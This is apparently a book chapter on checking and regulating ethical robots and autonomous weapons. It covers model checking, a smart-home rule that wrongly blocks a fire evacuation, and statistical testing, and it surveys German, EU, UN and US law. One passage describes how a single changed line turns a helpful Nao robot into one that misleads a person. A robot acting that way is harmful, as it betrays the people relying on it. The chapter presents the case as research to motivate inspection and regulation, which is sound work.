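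Learned systems are harder to verify than written rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest having a machine learn its rules but store them as explicit statements that a checker can read. MedEthEx's four-line rule about refusals is a good example. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) also combines learning with explicit rules for robot arms, because purely learned systems often lack formal guarantees.

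### A correct program with the wrong rule

Dennis and Fisher found a mistaken rule in a system from one of their own projects. The system, a smart home, could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

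When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights on to leave the house. The software counted having the lights on as bad because it used electricity, and its rule forbade using a bad means to a good end, so it would not evacuate them. It was following the rule correctly, but the developers had overlooked how the rule would apply. Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve the system would have missed this too. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, so that the lights themselves are no longer bad.

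The best protection against such mistakes is a list of situations where everyone agrees on what should happen. For example, everyone agrees that the house must evacuate people in any fire. A model checker can then vary the time of day and every other background condition. A tester who tried only daytime fires would have missed this fault, because people could already see their way out.

When the right answer is less obvious, developers can ask experts. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100% in the Andersons' test with five ethicists, and that the most contested subject was whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that such a test checks a machine's answers but not its reasoning. They have a point, since a program could match the ethicists' answers to every test question by using a rule that gives wrong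 answers for other patients.

### One changed line

Someone can also make a rule wrong on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a game with two humanoid Nao robots and two buttons on the floor. One robot stood in for a person, who would win by going to the correct button but did not know which it was. The other robot, the person's assistant, knew which button was correct and could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing.

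About once a second, the assistant worked out where the person was heading and predicted the result of each of its five options. It then gave each result two scores, *p* for how far the person would end up from the wrong button and *r* for how far the robot would. One line of code determined which score the assistant tried to maximise.

| Version | Score to maximise | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
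| Helpful | *p* | Pointed to the correct button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *r* | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the person did |
| Aggressive | −*p* | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the correct one |

The aggressive version gained nothing from the person's loss. It needed the same knowledge as the helpful version, including the prediction that she would follow its advice. The demonstration was small, and the stand-in for the person always believed the assistant. A real person might stop trusting it after a few losses, but a nursing home resident may have no way to find out that a robot's advice about a medicine is bad.

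Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse, so regulation and legislation are needed. They seem right about misuse by the maker or owner, who can remove the check, but engineering can do more against outsiders. An inspector who model-checked the robot's program would also find the minus sign, provided the owner handed over the version the robot was really using.

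### Three thousand trials without a failure

A proof about a program cannot show that a camera will recognise a child in poor light. Developers usually begin with a *test set*, a collection of cases with known answers that they did not use to build the system. The physical-safety benchmarks for robots work this way.

Suppose a care robot completes 3,000 independent trials without once leaving a hot drink within a child's reach. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, its chance of passing every trial would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A robot with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000, but cannot say that it is zero.

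If the robot served 200 drinks a day and failed at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would make a mistake about every five days. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The trials must also be independent. If the tester ran 100 trials in each of 30 rooms, and the robot's failures depended on the lighting in the room, the test would be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and its result would be compatible with failure in nearly one room in ten. Testing a nanorobot on millions of cells from a single donor would give similarly limited evidence about its false triggers in other patients. Flying a weapon over an empty desert 3,000 times would give almost no evidence about whether it could recognise a funeral.

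Field trials test the software in conditions that a test set leaves out. A hospital can first run the software without letting it control anything, and compare its choices with the nurses' actions. An army could do the same with targeting software while people make the decisions. Investigators can examine the disagreements, but they will miss any mistake that the person and the software both make. The hospital could then let the robot act while a nurse stands ready to stop it.

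### Logs and monitoring

When a robot hurts someone, investigators need to know what its sensors detected and why it acted. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would store time-stamped records in a rugged unit and overwrite the oldest when full. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds. Even a day would be too short for a care robot that caused a pressure sore by leaving a patient in one position, since the sore might not appear until later. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) sets out a draft open standard for such recorders.

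Englert and colleagues would have each robot sign its log with a secret digital key built into the hardware. Anyone could read the log, but nobody could alter an entry without invalidating the signature. A signed entry could still be wrong. If a drone misidentified a farmer's tool as a rifle, the log would record a rifle, so investigators would also need the original image. They might not get it if the drone was destroyed in the attack and jamming had prevented it from sending its records. In a nursing home, detailed recording would intrude on residents' privacy, because the robot may be helping them to wash and dress.

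Winfield and colleagues want a probationary period for robots that reason about ethics, during which a group that might include users, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public reviews every ethical decision. After that, investigators would look only at accidents and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they usually outnumber injuries, so before anyone is hurt, a hospital might notice that nurses are stopping the robot more often. But staff may stop reporting near misses when they are busy, and a drop in reports could then look like an improvement.

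Some robots will also adapt to their users after release. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could keep rechecking its rules against standard situations and alert someone if a user's preferences had caused it to depart from ordinary ethics. For example, a care robot that had learned to stop reminding an impatient resident to take his tablets might fail a check involving a situation where missing a dose was dangerous.

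The main failures show up in different ways:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The program breaks its own rule | A model checker finds a run that ends in a forbidden action |
| The program never reaches a decision | The timer runs out and the robot takes its preset safe action |
| The rule is wrong | The robot follows its rule but gives the wrong answer in a situation where people agree |
| Somebody has changed the rule | The installed program differs from the approved version |
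| A sensor or estimate is wrong | The log conflicts with the original images, witnesses or injuries |
| Conditions have changed since the tests | Near misses rise, or staff stop the robot more often |

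## Writing harm into law

An inspector can check whether a robot follows its rule but does not choose the rule. Lawmakers usually want to choose at least part of it when a mistake could kill people who have no say in how the machine works. They can specify how the machine must make decisions, require a person to control it, require its manufacturer to follow a process for reducing risk, or define what damage somebody has to pay for.

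| Technique | Who must comply | Leading example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | The designer, when writing the software | Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act |
| Human control | The commander or operator, when using the machine | Draft international rules on autonomous weapons |
| Risk management | The manufacturer, before and after sale | EU law on medical devices |
| Liability | The manufacturer, after somebody is hurt | The EU's Product Liability Directive |

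### Germany's rule for unavoidable harm

Hardly any statutes tell a machine what to do when every option will hurt somebody. Germany's covers vehicles that drive themselves, without a driver, in areas the authorities have approved. Parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets these conditions:

- It aims to avoid damage and to reduce any damage it cannot avoid.
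- If it must damage one protected interest or another, it considers how important each one is and puts human life first.
- If it must endanger one person or another, it does not weight them by personal characteristics.

Suppose the brakes of a driverless shuttle fail on a hill. If it can steer into either a parked van or a cyclist, it must hit the van. If it has to hit either a 20-year-old cyclist or an 80-year-old pedestrian, it must not consider their ages.

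Nothing comparable to this German road law seems to exist for weapons or medical robots, so it is the best evidence of how much a legislature will decide in advance about unavoidable harm. Germany's parliament decided the questions on which people mostly agree.

The wording goes back to an ethics commission on automated driving that the transport ministry set up under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. In 2017 the commission published 20 rules. Rule 7 put human life above animals and property. Rule 9 banned distinctions based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and banned offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

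Parliament kept the priority for life and the ban on personal characteristics but left out the rest of rule 9, so the statute contains nothing about numbers. If the shuttle must hit either one pedestrian or three, it may presumably count them, since being one of three is not a personal characteristic. But the section does not require it to count, and a manufacturer whose software picked at random would seem to comply too. The section also does not settle whether the shuttle may protect its passengers by endangering a pedestrian.

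Read literally, the priority for life could require a car to break ten people's legs to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody else. No sensible court would read it that way, but a programmer has to specify how much risk of death the car should accept to prevent a given number of serious injuries, and the statute does not set that level.

### The hijacked aircraft

A ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in February 2006 is probably one reason for the silence about numbers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The court struck down that provision.

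The court held that shooting down the aircraft would violate the passengers' right to life and human dignity, because the state would be using their deaths as a means to rescue others. It rejected the argument that the passengers were going to die soon anyway, since human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. It also found it unrealistic to claim that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down. The judges doubted that officials on the ground could know in time what was happening on board. But they saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers. The court also found that the constitution did not give the federal government the power to use the armed forces in this way.

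The ruling does not settle the shuttle's case, because the government would have been killing passengers to save people on the ground, whereas the shuttle will hit somebody whatever it does. The shuttle's designer also writes the software long before anyone knows who will be on the hill. The ethics commission relied on this second difference, and thought that software designed to minimise the number of victims could respect everybody's dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

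That condition is hard to meet. Bus passengers travel in groups and cyclists often ride alone, so software that always spares the larger group would tend to move risk towards cyclists. Cyclists might still be safer than they are among human drivers, but they would gain less than other people. Simpson and Müller's policy G also benefits some people more than others, though it makes everyone safer.

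If the ruling applied to war, it would be much more restrictive than the law of war. In the earlier case of the rocket crew, the family beside the launch site is in the same position as the airline passengers, because a strike would kill them to save the town. The law of war still allows the strike if their deaths are not excessive. The court ruled on an operation outside war, so German law does not contradict itself. But a government could not simply copy its peacetime principles into a weapon.

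### What human control means

Besides its choice rule, the German law requires each vehicle to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The choice rule covers emergencies because nobody could expect the supervisor, who handles slower decisions, to intervene half a second before a crash.

For weapons, diplomats have focused on human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person does not have enough control if they press a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation.

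*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

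An officer could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without approving each shot. For example, she might send a torpedo into a stretch of sea that only enemy warships use, knowing how it recognises them and having set it to shut down after an hour. By contrast, an officer who hurriedly approves names from a list could fail the tracing condition. The tracking condition is still hard to meet. If an enemy ship surrendered, the officer would have a reason not to sink it, but the torpedo could respond to that reason only if its sensors could recognise a surrender.

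### The September text

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to A News, its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draw up the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

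The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory committee for the review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the session ran into the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock".

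The text begins by defining the weapons it covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded in the final week the group's understanding that its revised definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by selling an autonomous drone as a reconnaissance aircraft.

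The definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation. It applies when they specify only a category of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack, so it covers a drone that attacks any tank in a valley. It would probably not cover the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a vehicle the pilot has already selected.

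The text also affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But the states that accepted it disagree on what it requires. Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said the text should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

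Negotiators removed some of the most useful provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The final version no longer covers the design and development of weapons or mentions ethical considerations, and it refers only to the law of war, where earlier drafts covered all international law. It also omits the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

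Sometimes a single word caused the difficulty. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph. He explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing.

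Losing the requirements on reliability and traceability matters most for checking a weapon, because without them an inspector has no agreed standard to test it against. The chair later told the preparatory committee that people must still be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This could partly replace the lost requirements, but an army could claim to understand a weapon without publishing its error rate.

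The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought that even the fuller July draft lacked two important limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers.

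It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, so a weapon that attacks it may be acting on old information. A tank's status seldom changes. These limits would be much easier to check than "human judgement", because an inspector could look at the list of target types in the software.

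### Two more years of talks

The CCW's five-yearly review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the text. The campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

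Instead, early on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form the accord should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might focus on its shortcomings.

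The mandate leaves a treaty possible without committing anyone to it. A news article quotes the Red Cross as regretting that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Red Cross also urged states to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In October, 163 states had backed the resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament.

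Support was lower in Geneva. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The difference is unsurprising, because voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to much less than treaty talks do. The CCW also works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that 100 others support. Russia's objections to the procedure had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

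Russia argued against new rules at the preparatory committee in September, saying that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons. It sees no convincing argument for further restrictions and thinks that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. It accepts that people must control them, but would leave the form of control to each state. Austria replied at the same meeting that countries need legal clarity, because otherwise each will interpret the existing law in its own way and that law will weaken. It also warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

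Russia is right that an army that lets a drone bomb a village has no legal excuse. But the law of war does not specify how long a drone may search for targets, how large an area it may cover or how often it may be wrong. Under Russia's approach, each army would set these limits for its own weapons and could keep them secret. A treaty would add most if it set limits that outsiders could check, and the proposed ban on targeting people would do that better than another general reference to judgement.

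Even a clear treaty would be hard to enforce, because a software update could remove the need for a pilot's approval without changing the outside of the drone. The September definition helps a little, since it covers weapons that can select their own targets even if their operators normally approve each attack.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Countries took a similar route with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. It led many other countries to destroy their stocks, but five European states near Russia have recently withdrawn from it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might likewise influence their behaviour for years and then lose members when a war seemed close.

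### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and American officials have long argued that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

Its more specific provisions require designers to build weapons that finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

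The directive is more detailed than the September text in several respects, and it applies to development as well as use. But when there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, though not the separate legal review. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress or any other country. The directive determines who in the Pentagon must approve a weapon, and leaves those officials to decide how much civilian harm is too much.

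### Managing the risks of a medical device

Medical law puts most of its effort into what happens before anyone uses the device. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer works through the following steps:

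1. Identify the hazards and the ways in which people could be exposed to them.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
3. Compare each risk with criteria for what is acceptable.
4. Reduce the unacceptable risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures, and finally by giving warnings or training.
5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable overall.
6. Keep collecting information after sale and revise the estimates.

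The magnetic capsule from ETH Zurich illustrates the second step. Suppose that it takes the wrong branch of a blood vessel in 5% of attempts, and that 10% of wrong turns cause a stroke. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1, or one stroke in 200 patients. If the route has three forks with the same error rate, the chance of at least one wrong turn rises to about 14%, and the risk of a stroke to about one in 70.

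The manufacturer might reduce the risk by redesigning the capsule so that it cannot block an artery, or by adding software that stops it from releasing the drug when it is off course. A warning to surgeons should be the last resort, since it works only if a busy surgeon remembers it.

The manufacturer, not the standard, sets the criteria for whether a risk such as one stroke in 70 patients is acceptable, taking account of the law and accepted medical practice. If a risk fails those criteria and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.

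The EU's Medical Devices Regulation limits this freedom. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and the remaining risks must be acceptable weighed against the benefit to the patient. Manufacturers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a company would find it hard to justify a device only by comparing it with no treatment if a safer treatment were already in ordinary use. For most riskier devices, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a government, checks the manufacturer's work.

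The regulation's comparison also covers risks to people other than the patient. If a device shed radioactive particles that endangered a nurse, the manufacturer would weigh her risk against the patient's benefit. Separate radiation rules would also protect her.

### Classifying something very small

EU law sorts medical devices into four main classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Under a special rule, the class of a device that contains *nanomaterial* depends on how much of that material could enter the patient's tissues. A material generally counts as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

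| Potential for internal exposure | Class |
|---|---|
| High or medium | III |
| Low | IIb |
| Negligible | IIa |

The word "nanorobot" therefore has no legal effect. The swimming robots from Pennsylvania and Michigan are hundreds of micrometres across, so their overall size would not bring them under the nanomaterial rule. The much larger ETH Zurich capsule might fall under it because of the particles inside. Other rules could still put either device in the highest class, for example if it operated in the brain or central blood vessels.

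EU law may treat many of these inventions as medicines rather than medical devices. A product counts as a medicine if it achieves its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. The DNA tube opens mechanically, but it treats the tumour by releasing thrombin, so regulators would probably class it as a medicine. A single-use capsule sold already filled with a drug would generally come under medicines law too, though its device part would still have to meet the safety requirements for devices.

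The difference matters because medicines have a separate approval system, in which a company must show that its product is safe and effective, usually through several stages of human trials. That system is good at measuring how often patients have strokes, but it suits a programmable robot less well, since a new program could change where the robot goes without changing its ingredients.

### The AI Act and its military exemption

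The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for medical devices that use artificial intelligence. A device generally counts as *high-risk* under the Act if a notified body has to assess it and the AI is either the device itself or a part its safety depends on. The manufacturer of a high-risk device must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it.

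These high-risk duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, the Medical Devices Regulation still applies to a surgical robot, including its software.

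The AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the medical standard ISO 14971, because manufacturers must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. If a care robot washed a man with the door open, a manufacturer who followed only ISO 14971 might record no harm unless the man became ill. The Act would also require the manufacturer of a high-risk robot to consider the man's privacy.

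Two sets of requirements can also conflict. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 studies from 2018 to 2025 and found 261 challenges but only 113 recommendations. The challenges raised most often concerned the regulatory framework, including the different approaches to risk management in the AI Act and the device regulation. There were also no *harmonised standards* for AI medical devices, which are technical standards that a company can follow to show that it meets EU law. Without them, some companies use guidance from the American regulator instead.

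The Act applies only to systems that count as AI, and whether a system counts does not depend on how much damage it could do. A DNA lock can cause a fatal clot but performs no computation that would count under the Act. A simple robot that follows a rule written entirely by a programmer may also fall outside the Act, while a medicine reminder with a learned rule may be covered.

The Act does not apply to AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including the software in weapons. If an army lent a surveillance drone to the police, the Act could apply to the police work. The lawmakers' main reasons were that defence remains largely a national responsibility and that the law of war is the better framework for lethal force. The result is still odd, because the Act may require a European company to keep detailed logs for software that schedules a nursing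 home's staff but does not require any for software that chooses which vehicle to destroy.

### Paying for the damage

Liability law leaves the designer free to choose how the machine works but makes the manufacturer pay if a defect injures somebody. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so it covers a faulty update as well as a faulty motor. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

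The directive lists the damage for which a person can claim:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

If a lifting robot freezes and leaves a resident hanging above the bath for an hour, and a doctor diagnoses her with post-traumatic stress disorder, she has suffered damage under the directive. Ordinary fear and embarrassment are probably not enough by themselves. A loss of privacy or an act of discrimination is not enough either, although other laws may provide compensation.

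The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely.

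Compensation can give manufacturers an incentive that conflicts with the German choice rule. Courts commonly base part of an award on lost earnings, so killing a young surgeon may cost a manufacturer more than killing a retired cleaner. A carmaker that programmed its vehicles to minimise expected payouts would be weighing people by age and income. Section 1e forbids this in Germany, and the incentive is a good reason to have a choice rule even where manufacturers already pay for the harm they cause.

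### A bus that changes sides

Suppose an army learns that the enemy is moving troops in white buses. It sends a drone with instructions to search a district for an hour and attack any white bus. The drone destroys a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but has since returned to its normal route, and nine villagers die.

A choice rule like Germany's does not fit the attack. Putting human life above property would not help, because the drone's purpose was to kill the soldiers on the bus. A ban on weighing people by personal characteristics would need an exception for whether they are fighters, since the law of war depends on that distinction. The ban could still stop a programmer from treating every adult man as a soldier.

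Under the September text, the drone would count as autonomous because the army gave it only a category of target. Its commander would need to exercise judgement and control, but she could claim that the one-hour limit and the district boundaries were enough. The Red Cross's proposal would clearly have prohibited the attack, since a bus is not military by nature. But if a pilot had selected that particular bus in the morning and the drone had followed it until the afternoon, the definition would probably not cover the attack, even though the same villagers would have died.

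Good risk management might have prevented the attack if the testers had asked how quickly a bus can change from military to civilian use. If they tested only the camera, the drone might have scored perfectly, because it found a white bus. The AI Act would not apply, and the government that wanted to use the weapon would conduct any legal review itself.

The families would have little chance of compensation from the manufacturer. The drone worked as designed, so it would be hard to call it defective, and courts are generally reluctant to judge decisions made in combat. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped make the system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding among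 other things that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom force is directed in wartime.

The American government later paid compensation under a 1996 settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability. The families of Iranian victims received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, so the payment for a child was half that for a working adult.

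### A clot in the wrong artery

Suppose a woman with cancer receives the DNA tubes that carry thrombin. A recent injury has released nucleolin from damaged cells near an artery in her brain. The tubes open there, a clot forms and she has a stroke.

The German rule would not have helped, because only one person was at risk. A comparable rule for medicine would have to rank parts of her body, perhaps by requiring designers to protect the brain before the kidneys. Most patients would agree with that example, but the ranking would soon become difficult because people disagree about choices such as whether to risk their hearing or their fertility.

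Nobody could have approved the opening of each tube, so requiring human control at that moment would amount to a ban. The patient's doctor can still exercise control beforehand by choosing the dose and checking for recent injuries. This would meet the tracing condition if the doctor understood what opens the tubes. The tracking condition is less likely to be met, because the tubes respond to a protein and not to the designer's reason for choosing it, which was to attack the tumour.

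Risk management is much more useful here. A careful manufacturer would list wounds as a hazard, look for nucleolin around damaged tissue and exclude recently injured patients from the first trials. But even if none of the 300 patients in a trial had a stroke, the risk could still be about 1%, and the trial would not measure the risk to the injured patients it excluded. The company would have to keep monitoring patients after the product went on sale.

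If she claimed compensation, the stroke would clearly count as personal injury. It would be harder to decide whether the tubes were defective, since patients cannot expect a cancer treatment to carry no risk. A clear warning about recent injuries would help the manufacturer's case. In most EU countries, the manufacturer could also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

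She would also have to address whether the tubes caused her stroke, because cancer itself makes strokes more likely. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 similar patients have a stroke without the tubes, and 25 in every 1,000 have one with them. At least 15 of those 25 strokes would not have happened without the tubes, so the chance that the tubes caused hers is somewhere between 60% and 100%. A larger trial would not narrow that range. The directive lets a court presume the causal link if she shows that the tubes were defective and that the defect is a likely cause of her stroke. The manufacturer may then rebut the presumption.
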